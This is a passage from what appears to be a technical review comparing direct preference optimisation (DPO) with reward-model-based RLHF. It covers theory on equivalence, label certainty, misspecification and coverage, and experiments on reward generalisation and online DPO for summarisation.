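The argument applies only if the reward model is trained on the same comparisons as the policy. A reward model that starts from a more capable pre-trained network, or trains on extra comparisons, has information that those comparisons don't contain. The inequality also does not account for how hard the information is to use. Swamy and colleagues compare this to Sudoku, where filling in more squares makes a puzzle easier to solve even if the original squares already determine the answer.

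They also argue that computing the optimal policy from a reward is much harder than computing the reward from the policy. Responses of two tokens, each either A or B, give a small example. β is 1, the reference policy makes all four responses equally likely, and the reward is 2 for BB and 0 for the others. A reward model only has to recognise BB. The optimal policy produces BB with probability 0.711, which requires choosing B as the first token with probability 0.807. That probability depends on the rewards of every possible continuation, and for a response of several hundred tokens, the policy needs such a probability at every step.

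Swamy and colleagues point out that DPO in effect learns a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning gives the value of each next action, taking into account what can follow. A Q-function is often more complicated than the reward, so a proof that two methods share an optimum doesn't show that they are equally good at finding it from limited data.

### Labels that look certain

The theorem that doesn't assume Bradley-Terry requires the best-fitting reward to be finite. Azar and colleagues show that this requirement is a problem when labels are certain or nearly certain. If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model can predict a probability of 1 only by making the reward difference infinite. The KL penalty then stops working, because the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability relative to y however large the penalty's weight β is.

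Few real preferences are unanimous, but they often look unanimous in small samples. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that appears as 100% in the data. With three annotators this happens about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512), and with one label per pair the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. The problem begins well before the preference reaches 100%, because the log-odds grow so fast near that point. A rise from 99% to 99.9% increases the reward difference slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%.

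They tested this on small problems with a separate parameter for each response. In one problem, the data contained a single comparison of each pair among three responses, and one response won both of its comparisons. At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always gives that response. In another problem, there were 1,000 equally good responses and 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons, so the ideal policy was the uniform reference. DPO put nearly all the probability on a few responses that had happened to win, and a larger β barely helped. These are extreme cases, because one comparison cannot correct another when each response has its own parameter. A language model shares parameters between responses and usually trains for only a short time.

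In theory, the reward-based method has the same problem because it has the same optimum. A reward model that fits unanimous labels perfectly also has infinite reward differences. Azar and colleagues argue that the reward-based method does better in practice because developers regularise reward models, which stops them from fitting the labels perfectly and keeps their scores finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument and warns that, without a learned reward, DPO may converge to deterministic answers.

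Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and all the labels favour one of them. Training of a reward model stops when its scores for the two differ by 3, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 95%. The optimal policy for this reward gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 3, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves. DPO run to convergence gives that response a probability of 1 at both values of β. But if DPO is stopped when its implicit reward difference reaches 3, it produces the same policy as the reward-based method. The KL penalty therefore keeps its effect because the reward model is not fully fitted to the labels, and a developer can get the same result by stopping DPO early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. A separate reward model makes it easier to regularise the fit without also fixing how far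 the policy moves.

Their solution, IPO, maximises the probability of winning instead of the log-odds, so unanimous labels no longer produce infinite rewards. IPO trains the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses towards 1/(2β). The loss (m − 1)² given earlier is the same up to a constant factor if its β is set to twice the KL weight.

The table gives the optimal probability of the better of two responses when the reference policy makes them equally likely.

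| People who prefer it | DPO or reward-based, β = 1 | DPO or reward-based, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

At β = 10, the step from 99% to 100% moves the DPO optimum from 0.613 to 1, but hardly changes IPO's.

IPO does not have the same optimum as the standard pipeline, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Azar and colleagues note that reinforcement learning could still reach IPO's policy if the reward were a response's average probability of being preferred. They chose a direct loss because estimating that reward and then running reinforcement learning can require a lot of resources. IPO's protection when labelers always prefer the same response comes from the reward being bounded, so a reward-based method could have it too.

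*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Both probabilities can fall sharply while the ratio stays at its target, as in the example above with A, B and C. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum is unique when the comparisons can include every response that the reference policy can produce. A fixed dataset for a language model contains only a tiny fraction of those responses, so the KL penalty constrains the policy less than the theorem suggests, and the same is true of DPO.

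### Whether equivalence depends on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs one more condition. They write δ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The formula for the optimal policy gives

δ_optimal = δ_ref + Δr/β,

where Δr is the true reward difference, which is positive. If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, δ_optimal can be negative, and the optimal policy still favours that response. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ_ref > −Δr/β for every pair in the data. Otherwise, they argue, DPO pursues only an advantage relative to the reference policy and settles on policies that contradict human preferences.

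Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5. Then δ_ref is log(0.01/0.5), about −3.91, which fails the condition that it be above −2. The RLHF optimum has δ = −3.91 + 2 = −1.91, so it favours the rejected response by about 6.8 to 1. If all the other responses have the same reward as the rejected one, training raises the probability of the preferred response from 1% to only 6.9%.

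DPO's optimum for this pair depends on both possible labels, since about 73.1% of annotators choose the better response and 26.9% choose the worse one. As in the earlier example with a reward difference of 1, the expected DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference, m, is also 1. Since m = β(δ − δ_ref), δ is again −3.91 + 2 = −1.91, so DPO's optimum favours the worse response by the same 6.8 to 1. Both methods therefore have the same shortfall, even though the pair violates the condition.

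The proof of the "only if" half reaches a different answer because it counts only the majority label. With that label alone, the loss falls from 0.313 at m = 1 to 0.201 at m = 1.5, so the RLHF optimum appears not to minimise the DPO loss. With both labels, the loss rises from 0.582 to 0.605 over the same range. Counting one label would also break the equivalence for pairs that satisfy the condition, because m equals Δr at the RLHF optimum for any reference policy. The population losses in Shi and colleagues' paper include both orderings of each pair. Neither their equivalence result nor that of Azar and colleagues requires the reference policy to favour the preferred response.

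Parts of Yang and colleagues' appendix also suggest that the two families have the same optimum. They accept that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of δ_optimal, and one of their later proofs uses the same formula for DPO's optimum as for RLHF's. They also state that RLHF prefers the rejected response when the condition fails, but they describe this as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, a description that also fits DPO.

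If a dataset contains only the majority label for a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as m grows. But a reward model fitted to the same data would also have an ever-growing reward difference. Azar and colleagues identified this problem, which occurs with any reference policy. Yang and colleagues' argument in effect compares DPO on one-sided labels with RLHF on the true reward, so the two methods do not use the same information.

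The theorem therefore doesn't establish a difference between DPO and RLHF. The condition identifies when the KL-penalised objective itself fails to reverse the reference policy's ranking of two responses. A smaller β can fix this. In the example, both methods make the preferred response the more likely one when β is below about 0.256.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The values of δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20. The violation rate is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, every extra token lowers the total probability of a response, so a long preferred answer can have a very negative δ_ref because of its length alone. Second, the average Δr/β implies a reward difference of about 0.02, at which Bradley-Terry predicts that the preferred answer is chosen only 50.5% of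 the time. The scores may be on a smaller scale than Bradley-Terry rewards, in which case the true violation rate is lower.

The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response outright. The experiment deliberately weakened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the remaining pairs for training. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were between 15% and 17%, and CPO's were between 24% and 28%. This suggests that a different objective helps when the reference policy is poor. The experiment did not include PPO or any other reward-based method, so it does not show whether those methods would have done better than DPO.

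## Proofs that the two families come apart

The equivalence theorems assume that reward models and policies can represent the same functions and that optimisation is perfect. Guaranteeing that the shared policy is also good requires enough data on the responses that matter. Without these assumptions, the methods can produce different policies, and neither family is always better.

### When a model class is too small

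A reward class is misspecified if it does not contain the true reward, and a policy class is misspecified if it does not contain the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues ask which method does better when one or both classes are misspecified. They assume perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference policy. They judge the result by the true average reward minus the KL penalty, since both methods aim to maximise that quantity.

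| Reward class | Policy class | Better method | Reason | Effect of online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Neither | Both find the optimal policy | Same optimum, by a different route |
| Adequate | Too weak | Reward-based, or a tie | It knows the true reward and picks the best available policy, while DPO picks the best fit to the comparisons | May not close the gap |
| Too weak | Adequate | DPO, or a tie | DPO can reach the optimal policy, while the reward-based method trains against a wrong reward | None needed |
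| Too weak | Too weak | A tie if the classes match, otherwise either | The result depends on which errors each class makes | Can beat both when the classes match |

A three-response example from the proofs shows how a weak policy class hurts DPO. Responses A and B each have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, β is 1, and the reference policy makes all three equally likely. The policy class requires C's probability to be the geometric mean of A's and B's, and allows neither A nor B to be more than about 55 times as likely as the other. The policy can therefore make C rare only by making A and B very unequal.

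The reward-based method learns the true reward and finds the best policy under these limits. This policy gives A a probability of 0.867, B 0.016 and C 0.117, or the same with A and B swapped, and the objective reaches 9.9. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons. Favouring A over B would improve its predictions for A against C, but worsen those for B against C by at least as much and contradict the even split between A and B. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy, where the objective is 8.

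With the weak policy class in this example, online DPO still returns the reference policy, even when it trains on new samples. Shi and colleagues draw these samples with a scheme called PILAF, which takes some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered copies of it, one further from the reference policy and one closer. When both classes are adequate, PILAF makes the DPO gradient approximate the gradient of the true objective, although the approximation gets worse as rewards get larger.

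The result reverses when the restriction is on the reward model instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can take any form, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit to the comparisons then gives all three responses the same score. Training on a constant reward doesn't change the policy, so the reward-based method's value stays at 8. DPO has no reward model, so the restriction doesn't affect it. It finds the true optimum, which splits nearly all the probability between A and B and has a value of 11.6.

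When both classes have the same restriction, the two methods return the same policy, and online DPO can do better than either. Shi and colleagues show this by changing the rewards to 24, 12 and 0. Ordinary DPO and the reward-based method both give probabilities of about 0.59, 0.13 and 0.28, with an objective value of 15.6. In online DPO, A becomes more common during training, so most new pairs include A. The comparisons of B with C, which move the policy in the other direction, then have less effect, and the value rises to 20.3. Online DPO has more information here because it receives true human preferences on the new pairs, while the reward model learns only from the original ones. Refitting the reward model on the same new comparisons might produce as large a gain.

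If both classes are too weak and one contains the other, either method can produce the better policy, even with the less accurate reward. In one example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the only reward function available wrongly scores A above B by 0.2. This function predicts the comparisons worse than the constant reward that DPO implicitly learns, but it leads to a better policy, with a value of 0.729 against 0.667, because favouring A incidentally makes C rarer. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons is therefore an imperfect guide to the quality of the policy it will produce. In another example, a reward from a richer class doubles the true gap between good and bad responses, and the reward-based method does worse than DPO.

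Shi and colleagues tested the main predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using a separate scoring model in place of the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its output layer and last block. The reward-based method beat online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward perfect, but lost in both settings with a weak reward model. The perfect reward was the scoring model itself, which is better than any reward model a developer could learn from comparisons.

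### How the choice of pairs changes DPO's answer

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO picks the implicit reward that best predicts the true preferences, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If some policy in the class matches the true reward exactly, the weights make no difference. If the class is too weak to include such a policy, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

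In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. The table gives the results at β = 10 with unlimited data.

| Training | θ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average reward |
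|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.968 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 1.014 |
| Reward-based, with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 1.018 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. This policy can fit that preference only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. Training therefore leaves the policy worse than the reference, even though every label follows the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited. With the true reward and perfect optimisation, the reward-based method cannot lower the average reward, because it can always keep the reference policy.

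This failure is worse than the one in Shi and colleagues' example, where DPO left the policy unchanged. But it requires lopsided data, and with equal numbers of each pair, DPO nearly matches the reward-based method. The comparison also gives the reward-based method an adequate reward class. A reward model with the same single parameter, trained on the same lopsided data, would make the same mistake as DPO.

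AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds a correction to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. It allows only corrections that leave the reward-based method's optimal policy unchanged, so in this example A and B must get the same correction. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 then split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can represent, and corrections of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The first part gives θ = −0.05, which is close to the reward-based optimum. This result doesn't depend on which pair dominates the data, as long as all three pairs appear.

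They also tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and evaluating on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The experiment included no reward-based method, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap that the theory describes.

### Why the policy has the harder target

A weak policy class favours the reward-based method and a weak reward class favours DPO, so it matters which weakness is more common. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A language model chooses one token at a time, and for each token y_t the optimal policy satisfies

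π*(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens) · exp( q*(y_t)/β ).

Here q* measures the value of choosing that token. For the last token of a response, it equals the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token,

q*(y_t) = β log E[ exp( q*(s)/β ) ],

where the average is over the next token s, drawn from the reference policy. The value of an early token thus depends on the rewards of all its possible continuations and on how likely the reference policy is to produce each one.

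In the earlier example with two-token responses, where BB has a reward of 2 and everything else 0, the value of starting with B is log( (e² + 1)/2 ), about 1.43, and the value of starting with A is 0, so the optimal probability of a first B is 0.807. If the reference policy instead follows a first B with a second B only 10% of the time, the value of starting with B drops to 0.49 and the optimal probability of a first B falls to 0.621. At 90%, that probability is 0.871. The reward is the same in all three cases, so the reward model's task does not change.

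Shi and colleagues use this to explain why a reward model much smaller than the policy is often enough. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

The argument is limited because the reward-based method also has to train a policy to match q*, and a network too small to represent q* is too small under either method. The reward-based method still has two advantages. It chooses among the policies the network can represent by their average reward instead of by how well they predict comparisons. It can also generate as many scored responses as it needs to learn q*, whereas DPO has to learn q* from the human comparisons alone.

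### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

With finite data, both methods make estimation errors even if their classes are adequate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive bounds on these errors for a simple setting. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of the response, and the log-probability under the policy is a weighted sum of d_P features, up to normalisation. They measure how far the trained policy's average reward falls short of the highest possible one, with no deduction for KL divergence. Apart from a term for the cost of the KL penalty, the shortfall from n comparisons is of order

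√(d_R/n) for the reward-based method and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Suppose d_R and d_P are both 100 and n is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the reward-based error is 0.1, while DPO's is 0.01 at β = 1, 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.01. A larger β reduces DPO's estimation error but keeps the policy closer to the reference, which increases the error caused by the penalty. Nika and colleagues balance the two by setting β to about √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of the same order. Which method has the smaller error then depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features. They expect the reward to need fewer in problems with many successive decisions, where the policy has to account for later steps.

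They also conclude that, at a fixed β and with equal numbers of features, DPO does better when there are many more comparisons than features and the reward-based method does better when there are fewer. This is hard to reconcile with the equivalence theorems. If both methods use the same features, and no limit on the size of the weights affects the result, they return the same policy at the same β, so their errors must be equal. The difference in the bounds must then come from the analysis or from the choice of β. Shi and colleagues also state that the two methods need the same amount of data in a linear model of whole responses. DPO's bound also assumes that there are enough comparisons, so it is least informative when they are scarce.

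Nika and colleagues' result on misspecification agrees better with the rest of the theory. If the best linear reward differs from the true one by up to ε, their bound for the reward-based method includes an extra error of 2ε that does not shrink with more data. When the policy class is adequate, DPO can avoid this error by lowering β as the amount of data grows. This matches the case in Shi and colleagues' table where only the reward class is too weak.

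Shi and colleagues use two-token responses to find a difference in data requirements that does not depend on misspecification. Each token has d features, but only k of the first token's features directly affect the reward. A reward with few relevant features is called sparse. The second token also contributes to the reward, through a feature constructed to depend on all d features of the first token.

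The reward model can leave that dependence in the second token's contribution and needs to learn only the k weights for the first. The policy can't do this because its second-token probabilities must sum to 1 after every first token, so anything that raises the score of all second tokens equally cancels out. The policy has to account for that increase in its choice of first token, following the formula for q*. DPO must therefore learn first-token weights that involve all d features, even though the true reward is sparse.

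Error in the theorem means the average squared error in the estimated reward differences over the training pairs. For reward learning it is at most of order k log d / n, where the log d factor comes from having to find out which features matter. For DPO it is of order d/n. With d = 100, k = 5 and n = 10,000, the errors are about 0.0023 and 0.01, ignoring constants, so DPO's is roughly four times as large.

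The proof uses a very special construction in which every compared response is one token repeated twice. Shi and colleagues design the second token's features by hand to destroy the sparsity, and fix its weights at their true values for both methods. The reward model is therefore given the complicated part of the reward and has to estimate only the simple part. The theorems do not extend directly to three or more tokens, although Shi and colleagues expect the same difficulty there. Zhang and colleagues, who use this theory to motivate DDO-RM, also call the constructions behind the theory's strongest separations "stylized".

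The error bound also depends on the estimator. Achieving the rate of k log d / n requires a search for the best set of k features, and there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 from 100. For a faster method, which penalises the total size of the weights, Shi and colleagues prove only an upper bound of order √(k log d / n), which is about 0.048 in the example and worse than DPO's 0.01. The faster method may do better in practice, but the theorem does not show that it beats DPO.

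The claim that DPO can't do better than d/n also holds only for large datasets, with n of order d² log d. For d = 100 this is about 46,000, so with 10,000 comparisons DPO can achieve an error of 0.01, but this is not a proven minimum. With 50,000 comparisons the two errors would be about 0.0005 and 0.002, in the same ratio as before.

A second theorem extends the difference to the quality of the final policy, but it is weaker. The upper bound on the reward-based method's loss shrinks like 1/√n, while the lower bound on DPO's loss shrinks like 1/n. With enough data, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound, and the theorem no longer shows that the reward-based method has the smaller loss.

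Real rewards may be sparse enough for some advantage to remain. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a reward model built on fixed features can work well with only 4.2% to 7.5% of them. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for the final layer of LLaMA 7B. At that size, d is only 1.6 to 2.9 times k log d, a smaller advantage than in the example with 100 features. The lower bound for DPO would apply only beyond roughly 140 million comparisons, far more than a typical preference dataset contains. The theorem identifies a way DPO can need more data, but experiments are needed to measure how much more. Shi and colleagues ran a small one.

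### Responses that the data do not cover

Coverage is how well the preference data represent the responses a policy might produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that offline methods such as DPO need much broader coverage than methods that sample from the policy during training.

DPO needs global coverage. There must be a constant C such that, for every policy in the class and every response,

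π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C.

This holds if the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 1/C. On-policy methods with a KL penalty need the same limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. This requirement, called local coverage, is much weaker because it excludes policies that the penalty would rule out anyway.

DPO and PPO apply the penalty for diverging from the reference to different responses. The DPO loss contains the log-ratio of policy to reference only for responses in the dataset, so a policy can move a lot of probability to other responses without raising the loss. PPO uses the policy's own responses to estimate its divergence from the reference. If the policy starts to produce a response that the reference rarely gives, that response appears in the next batch and receives a large penalty.

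In the earlier example where the data compare only A with B, DPO's loss was the same for a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.167 and 0.333 as for one that gives them 0.05, 0.017 and 0.933. The first policy has a KL divergence of about 0.09 from the uniform reference, and the second about 0.82. The reward-based method could choose the second only if its reward model scored C about 4 points above B, which is impossible if all the scores lie within a range of 2. More generally, if the scores lie within a range R, the best policy's divergence from the reference cannot exceed R/β, since otherwise the reference policy would have a higher objective value. DPO's implicit reward has no limit on its range, so this bound does not apply to DPO.

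Global coverage is unrealistic for language models. Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, so the reference policy must give some of them a probability below 10⁻⁵¹⁰. If the policy class includes policies that favour those sequences, C has to be extremely large. Taken literally, the theorem therefore gives DPO no useful guarantee on any real model.

The theorem's counterexample shows that a policy with a nearly correct implicit reward can lie far from the reference, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return that policy. Their own example also shows that global coverage is not enough. Its reference policy gives each of the three responses probability one third, so C is 3, and DPO still lowers the average reward. Coverage limits the damage from responses missing from the data, but it doesn't help when the policy class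 cannot fit the responses that are there.

Xu and colleagues make the related claim (Theorem 4.1) that every policy PPO can find after reward learning also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

The first half follows from Azar and colleagues' argument that the optimal policy for a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss. This holds even if that policy exploits errors in the reward model, so DPO can learn the same flawed policy.

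For the second half, Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. The DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the probabilities that the policy being trained gives A and B. This loss does not depend on C's probability and reaches its minimum when b is 0.

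| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO cannot produce the middle policy. The optimal-policy formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so if the reference probability of C is zero, the optimal policy also gives C zero probability, whatever the reward.

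The proof that the subset is proper depends on that exact zero. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, so in principle every response is possible. Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest between A and B. At β = 0.1, the middle policy is optimal for a reward model that scores C about 0.84 above A and B infinitely far below both. This reward model fits the single comparison perfectly, and the data don't constrain its score for C. PPO could therefore find this policy too, and the two sets of solutions are the same, as the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues implies.

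A weaker form of the argument still holds. The less likely C is under the reference policy, the higher the reward model must score it before PPO will choose it. If C has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is plausible for a long and unusual text, it needs a lead over A of about 23 points at β = 0.1. A reward model whose scores vary by only a few points would never produce that lead. The DPO loss, however, is equally low no matter how unlikely C is under the reference policy. In practice, the protection comes from the limited range of the reward scores together with a KL penalty on the policy's own samples.

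How training proceeds also affects whether DPO moves towards such a policy. If each response has an independent score in the softmax, the DPO gradient raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. C then becomes less likely relative to A, and training from the reference policy never reaches probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for A, B and C. In a neural network the responses share parameters, so an update computed from A and B can also raise C's score.

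Xu and colleagues observed this in a small synthetic test with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks, and the preference data covered only some of the 64 prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the optimal policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. The test shows that DPO can shift probability towards unseen responses even when the reference policy gives no response a probability of exactly zero, but such a small test is weak evidence of how often this happens in a language model.

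## Experiments on whether a separate reward model learns more from the same data

The theory gives conditions under which a separate reward model should learn more than DPO from the same comparisons, but it doesn't show how often real models meet them. To compare the two, researchers start a reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model and train both on the same preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then count how often each ranks the preferred response higher in new pairs. The reward model scores responses with its scalar output and the DPO policy with its implicit reward, so the main difference between them is the form of the reward.

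### Accuracy on new pairs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this comparison on Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three datasets: Anthropic's dialogues, human votes from the Chatbot Arena website, or UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They then tested it on new pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

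The explicit and implicit rewards did equally well on new pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of runs, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The gap had no clear relation to model size. Averaged over the three training datasets, it was 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 1.4 for Gemma-7B and 3.2 for Mistral-7B.

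There were exceptions when Gemma-2B was trained on the Arena votes. Its implicit reward did about 1 point better than the explicit model on two of the other datasets, and scored 60.1% against 56.3% on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. With either of the other training datasets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the difference in accuracy affects the final policy. They first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. In each round, the policy generated eight responses to every prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest reward became a new training pair. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Both versions used fresh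 samples, the same prompts and the same loss, so the difference comes from the reward. This is unusually direct evidence that a separate reward model helps, although it covers only one small model.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists weaker generalisation as the trade-off for DPO's simplicity. The Arena results are an exception, and later experiments found larger exceptions.

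### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues proved that reward-based and direct training share the same optima when their model classes match, so they designed an experiment that comes close to the theorem's assumptions. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 117,000 example summaries, then used about 93,000 preference pairs for all later training. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same pairs for one epoch. The only architectural difference was the reward model's output layer.

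For online DPO, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. Swamy and colleagues then trained the policy with the DPO loss, using the best and worst summary of each post as a preference pair. They used the same optimiser and settings for both methods, so neither can explain a difference in the results. They drew all the samples at once before training, so this was a single round of iterative DPO rather than continuous sampling. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the summaries of 600 posts.

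Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model beat offline DPO after the same number of gradient steps. The gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the amount of preference data varied. A round of online DPO also improved the policy that offline DPO had already trained, with no new human labels. A weak baseline is an unlikely explanation, since offline DPO was heavily tuned and scored higher than in earlier papers. The extra round also improved the training objective, so the gain does not depend only on GPT-4o's judgments.

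The gap alone doesn't show that the reward model was responsible, because online DPO also uses new responses. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before proposing their own.

| Possible explanation | Their evidence |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | The labels come from a reward model trained on the same data, so the samples add no information about human preferences |
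| Offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy | Both methods used the same regulariser, and in earlier work an added KL penalty did not fully close the gap |
| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely raised its win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy when all the training pairs came from one policy |
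| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also better on familiar ones, which still needs an explanation |

In the test with less varied data, Swamy and colleagues replaced the original pairs, which came from many different policies, with pairs that the fine-tuned model wrote and GPT-4o labelled. Online DPO from the fine-tuned model had been well ahead of offline DPO on the original data, but now only roughly matched it. This suggests that much of the 10 to 12 point gap came from training on the policy's own responses. The comparison isn't clean, because GPT-4o replaced the human labellers and also judged the results. Shi and colleagues cite this test as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy class is too weak, while Swamy and colleagues stress that a round of online DPO starting from the DPO policy still helped.

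To study the form of the reward, Swamy and colleagues added a third kind of model, which used the policy's token probabilities without comparing them with a reference policy's. The explicit reward model had the best validation likelihood on new human comparisons, followed by the model without a reference and then DPO. The order was the same in best-of-n sampling, which used each model's reward to pick from many summaries of the same post. Lin and colleagues had found no average difference between explicit reward models and DPO on data similar to the training data, but they measured only whether the ranking was right, whereas likelihood also depends on how confident each prediction is.

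### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, a difference computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. In their maze example, a judge only needs to learn that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others. Someone walking the maze needs to learn which way to turn at every junction, which requires comparisons that cover all of them.

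A reward model and a policy of the same size can represent equally complicated functions, so this difference would not matter if training searched all functions equally. But neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. According to the hypothesis, reward training finds a fairly simple reward that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies and so needs more data to find a good one.

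One piece of evidence comes from best-of-n sampling, where a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a larger one gave no clear improvement. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of online DPO should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction on two tasks.

In the first experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, which required very little planning. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. A round of online DPO raised the offline DPO policy's win rate by about 1 point at most.

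The second task kept the longer summaries but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Judging a summary by this measure requires the reference, and a model that can reproduce the reference can output it as its own summary. Online DPO didn't improve the score. A second epoch of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy hadn't reached the maximum.

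Both results fit the prediction, but the tasks also differ from the main experiment in other ways. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely answers. Many of the 25 two-word summaries of a post were probably identical, so the reward model had few distinct summaries to rank. In the ROUGE-L task, each offline pair was the best and worst of 25 samples from the fine-tuned model, so offline DPO started with the kind of data that usually only online DPO has.

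### An implicit reward can judge without writing

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO policy, which both writes and judges answers, does not need to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. This counts against a simple explanation suggested by the hypothesis, that the implicit reward is less accurate because the policy has to learn to write good answers first.

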